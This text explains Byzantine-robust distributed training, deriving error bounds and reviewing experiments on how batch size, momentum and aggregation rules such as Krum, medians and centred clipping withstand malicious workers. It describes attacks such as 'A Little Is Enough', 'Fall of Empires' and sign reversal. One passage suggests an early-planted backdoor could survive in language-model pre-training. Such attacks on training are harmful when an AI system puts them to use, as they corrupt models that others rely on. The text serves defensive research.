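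Honest gradients differ because the nodes have different data, which contributes at most K, and because their models differ. If the models have diameter D_t, smoothness limits the latter contribution to L·D_t. The rest is chance. Let e_j be the chance error in node j's gradient. For any two nodes,

‖e_j − e_k‖² ≤ 2‖e_j‖² + 2‖e_k‖² ≤ 2 Σ_i ‖e_i‖²,

and the expected value of the right-hand side is at most 2hσ_t². The diameter S_t of the honest gradients therefore satisfies

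S_t ≤ K + L·D_t + √(2h)·σ_t.

Averaging agreement lets attackers shift the average gradient by up to C·S_t. Attackers can thus turn the honest nodes' chance errors into a bias they can steer, which the nodes' own averaging does not remove. The honest average also has a chance error of σ_t/√h, which is much smaller than C·S_t when there are many nodes.

The agreement on parameters gives attackers another opening. Since it halves the disagreement that exists after each step,

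D_{t+1} ≤ ½(D_t + ηS_t/t),

and D_t settles near ηS_t/t. Attackers can shift the average model by C times a disagreement of this size. Dividing by η to express the shift as a gradient gives a contribution of order C·S_t/t. The learning rate has cancelled, so lowering it would not help. The contribution vanishes only because the agreement on gradients becomes more precise as t rises, which is why LEARN uses log₂ t halvings instead of a fixed number.

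Late in the run, then, the distance between the effective and the true gradient is at most

CK + aσ_t, where a = C√(2h) + 1/√h,

plus terms that shrink like 1/t. The table shows how this bound depends on the batch for six honest nodes and one Byzantine node, with σ = 20 and K = 3. It supposes that the agreement algorithm achieves C = 1/3, the smallest value possible, so CK = 1.

| Batch size | Noise in one node's gradient | Noise term aσ_t | Bound on the error |
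|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3.13 | 4.13 |
| 2,500 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 40,000 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

Increasing the batch from 100 to 10,000 examples removes most of the avoidable error, but increasing it from 40,000 to a million reduces the bound by only about a tenth, because nearly all the remaining error comes from differences in the data.

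To turn a bound on the error into a bound on the gradient, write E_t for the effective gradient's error G_t − ∇F(θ̄_t). The smoothness inequality, summed over T steps, gives an average expected squared gradient of at most

2F(θ_1)/(η(1 − 2Lη)T) + ((1 + 2Lη)/(1 − 2Lη)) · (average of E‖E_t‖²).

With η = ε/(12L), the factor in front of the error is (1 + ε/6)/(1 − ε/6), or about 1.1 for ε = 0.3. Under the guarantee, the squared gradient can be at most (1 + ε)² times C²K², so the factor in front of the error has to be close to 1, which is why the learning rate is proportional to ε. A bound on the average over the run is enough, because the nodes can use a shared seed to pick one iteration at random and return the models from it.

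### A schedule that stops growing

The squared error is at most

(CK + aσ_t)² = C²K² + 2CK·aσ_t + a²σ_t².

For small ε, the guarantee allows an excess of about 2εC²K² over C²K². The middle term is proportional to σ_t, so σ_t has to fall to order ε, and the batch has to rise to order 1/ε². If the data were identical, K would be zero and the middle term would disappear, leaving only a term in σ²/B_t like the one in the bounds for a server. With heterogeneous data, the noise adds to an existing bias, so the same amount of noise increases the bound more.

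Reserving half of the permitted excess for noise means keeping aσ_t below εCK/2, which takes a batch of

B = (2aσ/(εCK))².

In the example, the required batch is about 43,000 for ε = 0.3 and 391,000 for ε = 0.1. For a given C, halving K quadruples the required batch. Nodes with more similar data have a lower floor, so they need larger batches to come within a given percentage of it.

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020), the longer version of the paper with full proofs, gives the schedule as B_t = t until the batch reaches order 1/ε², and a constant batch after that. The whole run takes order 1/ε³ steps. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.1 the batch grows from 1 to 100 during the first 100 steps and stays at 100 for the other 900. With ε = 0.01, it grows for the first 10,000 steps out of a million.

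The batch can stop growing because the guarantee in LEARN only requires the norm of the true gradient to fall to about CK. At that norm, the noise-to-gradient ratio is σ_t/(CK), which a constant batch keeps at order ε. If the attack is weak, the gradient may well fall below CK and the ratio will then get worse, but the model will already have met the guarantee. A robust rule's condition, by contrast, requires an ever larger batch as the gradient vanishes.

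The growth phase lasts for only about a fraction ε of the run, so for small ε LEARN uses a large constant batch nearly all the time. The proof would also work if the batch started at its maximum size. Growing the batch saves computation in the early steps, when large errors have little effect on the average over the whole run. Growth therefore matters less than the intuition about shrinking gradients suggests, since the schedule does not depend on how fast the gradient actually shrinks.

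The published number of iterations also looks larger than necessary. In the simplified bound, the term 2F(θ_1)/(ηT) is roughly 24L·F(θ_1)/(εT), which falls to order ε once T is of order 1/ε². With B_t = t, the average of σ_t over T steps is about 2σ/√T, which reaches order ε at the same point. Order 1/ε² steps would then be enough, and the batch would grow throughout. This follows from the short derivation above and is not a theorem in the paper, but it suggests that the long stretch at a constant batch comes from the method of proof.

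The orders of magnitude leave out constants that a user would need. The ceiling depends on σ, K and C, and the learning rate depends on L. For a neural network, only C is known in advance, so in practice the user would have to choose the ceiling by trial.

### Identically distributed data

When K = 0, the guarantee for heterogeneous data would require the gradient to be exactly zero, which no finite run with noisy gradients can ensure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore give a separate algorithm for identically distributed data, HOM-LEARN. Its guarantee has no C²K² floor, so the expected squared gradient can be made as small as desired.

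The simplified argument shows where the difference comes from. With K = 0, the diameter of the honest gradients is at most L·D_t + √(2h)·σ_t. The models disagree only because the gradients do, so for a small enough learning rate D_t also shrinks in proportion to the noise. Every remaining source of error is then proportional to σ_t, and the average squared gradient is at most

c₁/(ηT) + c₂σ² · (average of 1/B_t),

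where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the problem and the agreement algorithm. Attackers still influence c₂, but more examples per node reduce everything that it multiplies.

A growing batch makes two features of LEARN unnecessary. First, the agreement on gradients no longer has to become more precise over time, because the remaining disagreement is proportional to the noise and vanishes as the noise does. Second, the learning rate no longer has to be proportional to ε, because a quantity that tends to zero still does so when multiplied by 1.5 or 2. With a fixed learning rate, reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps and a batch size on the order of 1/ε².

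ε appears to the same power as before, but its meaning has changed. For heterogeneous data, ε measures how close the run comes to a floor, and a user who accepts a gradient twice as long as CK can set ε = 1 and keep the batch moderate. For identical data, ε is the length of the gradient. As in the schedules for a system with a server, the batch then has no natural point at which to stop growing.

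For identical data El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point to the momentum method of Karimireddy and colleagues as an alternative to growing the batch.

### What the experiments measured

El-Mhamdi and colleagues implemented their algorithms with three models from ResNet, a standard family of image classifiers. They measured convergence by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven nodes, the fewest with which minimum-diameter averaging can tolerate one Byzantine node. They measured speed with ten nodes, comparing each algorithm with ordinary, unprotected collaborative training.

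The version based on minimum-diameter averaging made training at most 1.7 times slower with identically distributed data and almost three times slower with heterogeneous data. The version with reliable broadcast and the trimmed mean was a little over ten times slower, and heterogeneous data doubled its slowdown. The additional rounds of agreement on gradients presumably account for part of the extra time with heterogeneous data.

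Every run in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* used a constant batch of 100, the size that the linear schedule would reach at step 100, so the experiments do not test the growing batch. They do not test robustness either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues set f = 1, so the algorithm allowed for one Byzantine node, but they describe no attack. If all nodes behaved honestly, the convergence results show that the protection does not prevent learning, but not how well it protects.

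The proposed schedule would probably reduce the slowdowns relative to unprotected training with the same batch size. A node that averages 10,000 examples spends far longer computing than one that averages 100, but the vectors it exchanges stay the same size, so communication would take up a smaller share of each step. The total time would still rise, because the larger batch takes longer to process.

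### Later tests under attack

No published experiment appears to have tested LEARN's growing batch size against attackers. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) compares batches of 32 to 1,024 examples per worker under attack, but every run uses a constant batch size and a server. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022), a follow-up by some of LEARN's creators, tests a new decentralised algorithm, MoNNA, under four attacks. MoNNA uses momentum instead of growing batches, mainly to avoid the large number of gradients LEARN requires.

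The closest test comes from Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*. They used LEARN's minimum-diameter averaging and its rule of running about log t rounds of agreement at step t. Ten clients trained a small network on handwritten digits, and one of them sent its gradient with the sign reversed.

The clients' data were only mildly heterogeneous. Eight of the ten clients each held 10% of the examples of a given digit, one held 5% and one held 15%. Minimum-diameter averaging reached more than 91% accuracy on these data with a server but failed to converge without one. After round 100, some clients' models were learning well and others were not, and the poor models then produced poor gradients.

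Without a server, replacing the average of the selected vectors with their geometric median raised accuracy to 77.8%. A method that takes the midpoint of a box around possible geometric medians reached 78.8%. Cambus and colleagues conclude that methods based on the geometric median withstand this attack better than those based on the mean. Averaging also failed with two attackers, but that test used ten clients, and LEARN's theory requires thirteen for minimum-diameter averaging in that case.

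The failure with a single attacker is harder to dismiss, since ten clients are enough in that case and reversing a gradient is a simple attack. But it does not refute LEARN's guarantee, because Cambus and colleagues describe neither a growing batch nor any agreement on parameters, which LEARN uses to prevent models from drifting apart. Repeating the experiment with that agreement, once with a constant batch and once with a growing one, would show which of the two was needed.

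## What larger batches cost and gain at a fixed budget

If computation were free, every worker could use an enormous batch from the first step. In practice, an example that goes into a larger batch is not available for another update. Let the gradient budget M be the total number of single-example gradients that the honest workers compute in a run. With T updates and n(1 − α) honest workers,

M = T · B · n(1 − α),

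so doubling B halves the number of updates. Too small a batch gives attackers room, and too large a batch leaves the model undertrained.

### The best constant batch in theory

Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out which constant batch size gives the best guarantee for a fixed M. (Their paper is the published version of *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.) They start from a bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for training with momentum. The data are identically distributed, and the expected squared aggregation error is at most cαρ², as before. Write F₀ for the initial excess loss F(θ_0) − F*. The average expected squared gradient over T updates is then at most

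16 · √(σ²(1 + cαn)/(TBn)) · (√(10LF₀) + √(3cασ²/B)) + 32LF₀/T + 20σ²(1 + cαn)/(TBn).

At a fixed budget, TBn equals M/(1 − α), which does not depend on B. The bound therefore simplifies to

constant + P/√B + QB,

where P = 16σ²√(3cα(1 + cαn)(1 − α)/M) and Q = 32LF₀n(1 − α)/M.

The constant term covers most of the ordinary noise. It doesn't depend on batch size because momentum averages over steps, so a hundred batches of one example reduce the noise about as much as one batch of a hundred. The P/√B term comes from the attackers, so it vanishes when α = 0, and it shrinks as the batch grows. The QB term grows with the batch because a fixed budget then allows fewer updates.

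Setting the derivative to zero gives B^(3/2) = P/(2Q), and hence the best batch size

B* = [3cα(1 + cαn)σ⁴M / (16L²F₀²n²(1 − α))]^(1/3).

For a given problem and number of workers, B* is proportional to σ^(4/3) · M^(1/3) · [cα(1 + cαn)/(n(1 − α))]^(1/3). B* rises with the noise, the budget and the share of Byzantine workers. It grows only with the cube root of the budget, so multiplying the budget by eight doubles the batch size and quadruples the number of updates.

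The table shows the bound for the running example of 16 workers, two of them Byzantine, with σ = 20 and L = 1. It assumes c = 1, a budget of one million gradients and a starting gradient of 10, which makes F₀ = 50.

| Batch size | Updates | Attackers' term P/√B | Too few updates, QB | Whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71,429 | 6.4 | 0.02 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 7,143 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 13.8 |
| 27 | 2,646 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 13.4 |
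| 100 | 714 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 0.2 | 22.4 | 34.2 |

The best batch size is about 27, but any size from 10 to 100 gives a bound within 8% of the lowest. Going far above the optimum does more harm than going far below it.

Without attackers P is zero, so the bound is lowest at the smallest possible batch. Yang and colleagues warn against taking this as advice. The bound measures computation only in gradients, but a batch of one example also requires the most updates, each with its own round of communication, and leaves most of a graphics card idle. When nobody attacks, choosing a batch size is the usual trade-off between accuracy and running time.

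### Accuracy with and without attackers

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with eight workers. Every run lasted 160 epochs, so a batch of 32 images per worker allowed about 31,000 updates and a batch of 1,024 only about 1,000. For each setting, they tried eight initial learning rates between 0.1 and 20, each decayed along a cosine curve, and kept the best result. The Byzantine workers used the "A Little Is Enough" attack, sending values that stay within the spread of the honest workers' values. The table shows the final test accuracy with centred clipping.

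| Batch size | No attackers | One attacker | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.52% | 86.55% | 72.83% |
| 64 | 91.74% | 88.59% | 79.45% |
| 128 | 90.63% | 88.94% | 84.94% |
| 256 | 89.40% | 88.46% | 87.25% |
| 512 | 88.78% | 88.29% | 87.46% |
| 1,024 | 85.50% | 84.88% | 83.70% |

Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increases accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when there are three attackers and lowers it by 3.7 points when there are none. If these were the only two possibilities, the larger batch would give higher expected accuracy whenever the chance of an attack exceeded about one in five.

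At a batch size of 32, three attackers lower accuracy by almost 20 points, but at 512 they lower it by only 1.3. Most of the remaining shortfall from 92.52% therefore comes from the smaller number of updates. At 1,024, accuracy is lower in every column, with or without attackers.

The other rules gained even more. With three attackers, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 took the coordinate-wise median from 33.11% to 83.25%, Krum from 38.55% to 83.42%, and the geometric median from 63.11% to 86.95%. Choosing a large enough batch mattered more in this experiment than choosing the right rule, as the gap between the best and worst of the four rules shrank from 40 points at a batch size of 32 to about 4 at 512.

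### How well the formula fits

The next table gives the batch size with the highest accuracy for each rule.

| Rule | No attackers | One attacker | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 32 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Geometric median | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Centred clipping | 32 | 128 | 512 |

When the number of attackers increases from one to three, the best batch size doubles or quadruples. For a fixed M, the formula predicts growth by a factor of between 1.6 (for very small c) and 2.3 (for very large c). But Yang and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, and more attackers take a larger share of the images, so M fell from 7 million to 5 million. With that fall in M, the formula predicts a factor of between 1.4 and 2.1.

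The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but is too coarse to test the cube-root relationship. The batch sizes are powers of two, Yang and colleagues report one accuracy per setting, and some of the best batch sizes were only slightly better than another size. With three attackers, Krum's accuracy was only 0.03 points higher at 1,024 than at 512, and centred clipping's was only 0.21 points higher at 512 than at 256.

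The formula also relies on a definition of a robust rule that Krum and the medians do not satisfy. Yang and colleagues repeat the analysis with a definition that covers them, in which the squared error is at most a multiple of the average squared distance between the honest vectors and their mean. For Krum this multiple is positive even without attackers, because Krum returns a single noisy vector, so the best batch size no longer falls to zero. For eight workers, the revised formula makes Krum's best batch only about 8% larger with one attacker than with none, whereas in the experiment it rose from 32 or less to 512.

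This is probably because the proof treats every aggregation error as if an attacker had chosen it to do harm. Without attackers, Krum's error is mostly random, so it largely cancels out over thousands of updates. The formula is therefore more reliable for deciding whether to raise or lower the batch size than for choosing its exact value.

### Other attacks

The best batch size also depends on what the attackers do, which the formula does not account for because it covers the worst case. Yang and colleagues simulated a crude failure in which three workers sent −10 times their true vectors. Krum was most accurate at a batch size of 32, with 91.09%, and fell to 85.68% at 1,024. Centred clipping stayed near 89% from 32 to 128 and fell to 83.93% at 1,024. Vectors that far from those of the honest workers stand out even when the honest workers' vectors are noisy, so the extra averaging in a larger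 batch helps little.

Larger batches helped some aggregation rules against the "Fall of Empires" attack, in which colluding workers send a small negative multiple of the honest workers' average. With centred clipping, accuracy rose from 83.60% at a batch size of 32 to 88.48% at 256, then declined. With the coordinate-wise median, it rose by at most 0.3 points, at a batch size of 64, and had fallen to 78.76% by 1,024.

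Krum's accuracy was 10% at every batch size, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Krum's known weakness against the attack. The colluders send identical vectors, which gives them low Krum scores. Krum's guarantee also requires nine workers to tolerate three attackers, so it did not apply to this experiment.

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could compare batch sizes by their worst results. With centred clipping, the lowest accuracy across these three attacks and the run without attackers was 84.94% at a batch size of 128, 87.25% at 256 and 86.24% at 512. By that standard 256 was the best choice, although 512 was slightly better against "A Little Is Enough".

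Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with heterogeneous data and one attacker. With the geometric median, accuracy rose from 10.16% at a batch size of 32 to only 32.90% at 512. They then added nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with an average of the vectors closest to it before the rule runs. This raised accuracy to 80.56% at 32 but to only 58.78% at 512, so the advantage of large batches can disappear once the server uses a better rule. They suggest that mixing lowers c and therefore the best batch size, but they say that the effect of batch size on heterogeneous data needs further study.

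### Normalised momentum

Large batches reduce accuracy even without attackers, and researchers who train with large batches for speed often counter this by normalising the update. Yang and colleagues do the same with the server's result R:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · R/‖R‖.

Every step then has length η, regardless of the length of R. A run with few updates can still cover the necessary distance, and attackers can change the direction of a step but not its length. Steps do not shrink on their own near a minimum, so the learning rate has to decrease during training.

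At a fixed budget M, two terms in the bound depend on the batch size B. One is proportional to √(B/M) and reflects the loss of updates, and the other is proportional to 1/√(BM) and reflects noise. Both shrink as 1/√M, so the best constant batch size, which balances them, does not depend on M. It is proportional to σ²/(n(1 − α)LF₀), times a factor that rises with the share of Byzantine workers. In this theory, a defender with a larger budget should use all of the increase for more updates and keep the batch size the same.

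The table compares ordinary and normalised momentum with three workers using "A Little Is Enough".

| Rule | Ordinary, B = 32 | Normalised, B = 32 | Ordinary, B = 512 | Normalised, B = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 38.55% | 43.47% | 83.42% | 85.12% |
| Geometric median | 63.11% | 69.45% | 86.95% | 89.13% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 33.11% | 61.28% | 83.25% | 86.03% |
| Centred clipping | 72.83% | 78.50% | 87.46% | 88.53% |

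Normalising helps at both batch sizes, but the larger batch helps more for every rule. Against "Fall of Empires", however, normalising helps the geometric median more than the larger batch does. Normalising at a batch size of 32 raises its accuracy from 78.36% to 88.55%, while increasing the batch size to 512 without normalising raises it to 84.09%.

Normalising also reduces the accuracy lost with larger batches when nobody attacks. With centred clipping and a batch size of 1,024, it raised accuracy from 85.50% to 88.47%, recovering about 40% of the drop from the accuracy at a batch size of 32. With Krum, it made no real difference at 1,024.

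### Running time

At a fixed budget, a larger batch also shortens the run, because the workers exchange vectors less often and use their graphics cards more fully. The table gives times for ordinary momentum with centred clipping. Yang and colleagues timed the full run without attackers, since attacks hardly change the honest workers' computation. The last two columns are for three Byzantine workers using the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

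| Batch size | Full run of 160 epochs | Time to 75% accuracy | Time to 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,007 s | never | never |
| 64 | 986 s | 727 s | never |
| 128 | 522 s | 77 s | never |
| 256 | 367 s | 87 s | 292 s |
| 512 | 315 s | 87 s | 208 s |
| 1,024 | not reported | 151 s | never |

Increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 makes the full run almost four times as fast. Going from 256 to 512 shortens it by only 14%, presumably because the graphics cards are by then nearly fully used. Up to that point, a larger batch at a fixed budget lowers accuracy when there is no attack, but it doesn't make the run slower.

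### No direct test of a growing batch

All of these runs used a constant batch size. The most important test of a growing batch would compare two runs with the same budget and the same attackers, with the batch growing in only one. A non-exhaustive search found no published experiment of this kind.

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) also compares batch sizes under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, again keeping each size constant during training. It simulates 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. At a batch size of 64, six of the nine aggregation methods, including the plain average, ended at 10% accuracy. The methods became more robust as the batch grew towards 2,500 images, each client's entire share of the data, but most still failed at that size. The number of rounds appears to have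 stayed the same, so the largest batch used about 39 times as much computation as the smallest. The experiment therefore shows that larger batches help when total computation can grow with them, but it gives little evidence about their effect at a fixed budget.

Some indirect evidence favours increasing the batch size during training. On CIFAR-10, Smith and colleagues' growing schedule matched the accuracy of the usual schedule with about a third as many updates, most of them in the epochs with small batches. A growing batch might therefore avoid much of the accuracy loss that Yang and colleagues saw with large constant batches. But Smith and colleagues tested without attackers, who could do damage early in training, while batches are still small.

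Theory also points towards growth, at least for strongly convex losses. In the recursion derived earlier for robust aggregation, each step multiplies the expected excess loss by at most r = 1 − μ/L and adds an error proportional to 1/B_t, which includes the attackers' contribution. By the end of the run, the error from step t has shrunk by a factor of r^(T−1−t), so the total is proportional to

Σ_t r^(T−1−t)/B_t.

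For a fixed number of steps and a fixed total Σ_t B_t, this sum is smallest when B_t is proportional to r^((T−1−t)/2). The batch then grows by a factor of 1/√r per step. With μ/L = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it grows by 0.5% per step and about 150-fold overall, and the sum is 2.5 times smaller than with a constant batch. With 300 steps, the sum is only about 15% smaller, because errors from early steps have less time to fade. These figures compare upper bounds, not actual runs, and early errors may not fade as reliably when training a neural network.

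### Counting the examples in a growing schedule

When the batch size grows geometrically, the later batches use most of the examples. If it grows by a factor of 1/0.99 per step, a long run uses about 100 times as many examples as its last batch contains, and the last 69 steps use half of them.

In the running example with κ = 2, the batch must grow from 16 to 1,600 as the gradient falls from 10 to 1. At the guaranteed rate for μ/L = 0.01, this takes 458 steps and about 158,000 examples per worker. A constant batch of 1,600 would use about 733,000, so growing the batch saves nearly four-fifths of the computation. The next tenfold fall, from 1 to 0.1, takes another 458 steps but 15.8 million examples. Growing the batch reduces the computation in the early steps, but it does not change how steeply the number of examples rises with the accuracy required.

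Linear growth saves less, because a batch that grows from 1 to T over T steps still uses about T²/2 examples, half as many as a constant batch of size T.

Growing the batch, rather than starting at its full size, saves little computation in LEARN, the decentralised algorithm from *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. LEARN takes order 1/ε³ steps, nearly all with a batch of order 1/ε², so each node processes order 1/ε⁵ examples. Halving ε multiplies the number of examples by 32. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.1 each node processes 5,050 examples while the batch grows and 90,000 afterwards. Starting at the full batch size would take 100,000, so growth saves about 5%. With ε = 0.01 it saves about 0.5%.

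Here ε is a relative excess over a floor, so the exponent can't be compared with the one for reaching a gradient of length ε. If LEARN needs only order 1/ε² steps, as the simplified derivation suggested, the required computation falls to order 1/ε⁴, and growing the batch saves about half of it.

### When language-model developers enlarge the batch

Developers of large language models already raise the batch size during training, but for efficiency, not security. *LIBRA* (2026), which presents a system for adjusting batch size, lists several hand-tuned schedules. Llama 3's batch size grew from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens per update, and MiniMax-01's grew from 16 million to 128 million in three doublings. *LIBRA* also cites Merrill and colleagues, who found that OLMo 1B reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates when the batch grew along with the critical batch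 size.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, studied when to enlarge the batch if the total amount of data is fixed. They model the excess loss at training time t as roughly

t^(−s) + ησ² ∫ (t − τ + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))/b(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to t,

where training time is the learning rate times the number of steps, and b(τ) is the batch size at time τ. The first part is what remains to be learned, and it depends only on training time. The integral adds up past noise, which fades as training continues. A smaller s means a harder task, and β describes how fast the importance of successive features in the data declines.

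For easy tasks, with s > 1 − 1/β, the best schedule increases the batch size throughout. For hard tasks, it keeps the batch at its minimum for most of the run, which allows more updates, and raises it only near the end. The early noise does little lasting harm because its effect fades quickly. In experiments, the loss after the switch soon matched that of a run that used the large batch throughout, even in models with 1.1 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. In a detailed comparison of switching points, the best time to switch was after about 70% of the tokens.

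Other studies also find that large batches are most useful late in training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), the batch starts at 0.49 million tokens and quadruples whenever progress slows. A schedule that ends at 7.8 million tokens reaches nearly the same loss as a constant batch of that size, using about a quarter of the data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the batch size that needs the least data to reach a target loss is larger when the target is lower.

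How much a larger batch worsens the model depends on whether it exceeds the critical size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens reached losses within 0.004 of each other on the same 10.4 billion tokens, once each had a suitable learning rate. In that range, a defender could make the batch eight times as large with almost no increase in loss. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' image classifiers already lost accuracy when the batch doubled from 32 to 64.

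None of these language-model experiments included attackers, and the advice to switch late may be unsafe when some workers are Byzantine. If the batch doubles after 70% of the tokens, 82% of the updates use the smaller batch. The noise that honest workers add to those updates fades, but attackers can push in one direction throughout, and a backdoor planted early might remain after the switch.

The best batch size also depends on the learning-rate schedule. Li and colleagues, who model the loss with a constant noise scale, find that the best batch size at each step is proportional to the current learning rate divided by the square root of the sum of the learning rates for the remaining steps. With a constant learning rate, the best batch size doubles by three-quarters of the way through training and grows steeply after that. With a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, it stays constant,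 and with a cosine schedule it shrinks towards the end. Their schedules improved compute efficiency by 6% to 15%.

They also trained nine pairs of models on equal numbers of tokens. In each pair, one run lowered the learning rate and the other raised the batch size so that η/B was the same at every step. The run that lowered the learning rate reached a lower loss in all nine pairs, by 0.017 to 0.743, and the gaps were widest where the growing-batch run had to use a very small learning rate. So the two methods are less interchangeable than Smith and colleagues' rule implies, and a defender who grows the batch instead of lowering the learning rate may lose accuracy.

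Under attack, the best batch-size schedule could be quite different, because a lower learning rate does not remove a steady bias from attackers. With a cosine learning-rate schedule, the batch-size schedule that is most efficient for honest workers uses its smallest batches at the end of training, when attackers could most easily misdirect the model because the true gradient is small.

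## Momentum and variance reduction as alternatives

A larger batch reduces noise by averaging over more examples at the current model. A worker can instead reuse gradients that it computed at earlier steps, which takes no extra examples. Momentum keeps a running average of these gradients. Variance reduction occasionally computes an accurate gradient and updates it in between with corrections that take little computation. Like a larger batch, both techniques make honest workers' messages more alike. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* calls worker momentum the leading approach in the field, so it is the natural benchmark for a growing batch.

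### Worker momentum as an average over time

With worker momentum, each honest worker sends the server a running average of its gradients instead of its latest gradient g_t:

u_t = βu_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t,

where β lies between 0 and 1. A gradient from k steps ago has weight (1 − β)β^k in this average. If the noise is independent from step to step, with variance σ²/B each time, the noise in u_t settles at a variance of

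(σ²/B) · (1 − β)² Σ_k β^{2k} = (σ²/B) · (1 − β)/(1 + β).

This is a 19-fold reduction in variance at β = 0.9 and a 199-fold reduction at β = 0.99. In the running example, with σ = 20 and B = 100, β = 0.9 lowers each worker's noise from 2 to 0.46, as if the worker had averaged 1,900 examples. That is more than the 1,600 examples a robust rule with κ = 2 needs when the true gradient is 1. The worker computes no extra gradients and stores one extra vector.

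The averaging has to happen at the workers. If the server applies momentum to the aggregated result instead, the robust rule still receives noisy gradients, and attackers can still give its output a steady bias that averaging over time does not remove.

The drawback of momentum is that it averages in gradients from earlier steps, and the model has moved since. The gradients in the average are β/(1 − β) steps old on average, which is 9 steps at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. If each step moves the model by η times a vector about as long as the gradient, L-smoothness limits the resulting error to roughly ηLβ/(1 − β) times the gradient's length. With L = 1 and β = 0.9, this limit is 9% of the gradient's length for η = 0.01 and 90% for η = 0.1.

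When the data are identically distributed, all honest workers' momentums lag by the same amount, because the workers computed their old gradients at the same past models. The lag therefore does not add to the differences between honest workers that attackers can exploit. Farhadkhani and colleagues accordingly treat the differences between honest workers' momentums as a separate error from the distance between the average momentum and the true gradient. Raising β reduces the differences but increases the distance.

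### Small biases repeated over time

A rule that uses only information from the current step can limit the attackers' influence at every step and still fail over a whole run, because attackers can push in the same direction each time, while honest noise changes direction and largely cancels. This is the idea behind the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, described earlier, which shows that any method that does not track individual workers can have an excess loss of order ασ²/μ, however long it trains.

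Their theorem assumes a fixed σ², so it does not directly cover a growing batch. In the proof, Byzantine workers imitate rare but genuine gradients that shift the minimum. If the batch grows, the genuine shift has to be consistent with the noise at every step, including the least noisy one. Treating each batch average as a single draw with variance σ²/B_t, the same construction gives an excess loss of order ασ²/(μB_T), where B_T is the largest batch so far. This result is an adaptation of the proof, not a published theorem. The argument therefore still holds at any given batch size, but this lower bound on the excess loss falls towards zero as the batch grows.

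The one-parameter loss ½θ² shows why the biases need not build up. If attackers shift the server's result by −b_t at step t, the model's offset from the minimum is

η Σ_k (1 − η)^k b_{t−k}.

The effect of old shifts fades because later gradient steps move the model back toward the minimum. A constant shift still leaves an offset of equal size. But if the batch starts at 100 examples and grows by 10 per step, the largest possible shift falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 after 1,000 steps, and the offset falls with it.

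Where the loss is flat, nothing pulls the model back, so the shifts add up. Their sum stays finite only if the batch grows faster than t², the same rate that Friedlander and Schmidt's theorem requires for convex losses. A slowly growing batch is therefore a weaker defence on flat losses than on strongly convex ones.

The lower bound also requires the number of Byzantine workers to be at least 4(1 + log t) after t rounds, or about 41 for 10,000 rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a group of 16 workers, though attacks such as "A Little Is Enough" show that repeated biases do damage in groups of that size too.

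### Why a lower learning rate helps once workers have momentum

Without momentum, lowering the learning rate leaves the attackers' bias in place, but with momentum a slower-moving model lets workers average over a longer past. Farhadkhani and colleagues link the two settings by the formula

β = √(1 − 24ηL).

For small η, this makes 1 − β about 12ηL. The noise variance is then multiplied by about 6ηL, while the lag relative to the gradient's length, ηLβ/(1 − β), stays near 1/12. Reducing η tenfold therefore reduces the noise variance about tenfold without increasing the relative lag.

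The table shows the formula's results for the running example with L = 1 and B = 100, assuming that the attackers' shift remains a quarter of each honest worker's noise.

| Learning rate | β | Average age of the gradients | Noise per worker | Attackers' shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.872 | 7 steps | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.988 | 82 steps | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9988 | 832 steps | 0.05 | 0.01 |

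Without momentum, the shift would be 0.5 in every row. However, with a tenfold lower learning rate, it takes about ten times as many steps to cover the same distance. Momentum adds no computation to a single step, but the small learning rate it needs makes the run longer.

### A guarantee for many robust rules

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that momentum works with a broad class of rules. They call a rule resilient if, for every group of n − f vectors among the n it receives, the distance between its output and the group's average is at most λ times the group's diameter, where λ is a constant that depends on the rule. The honest workers' vectors form one such group, so the definition covers them even though the server does not know which workers are honest.

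No rule can have λ below f/(n − f). With 16 workers and two attackers, this limit is 0.14, and the proven values are 0.29 for minimum-diameter averaging, 1.07 for the trimmed mean, about 2 for the geometric median and a variant of Krum, and 4.3 for the coordinate-wise median. (The values for the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median are lower for models with very few parameters.)

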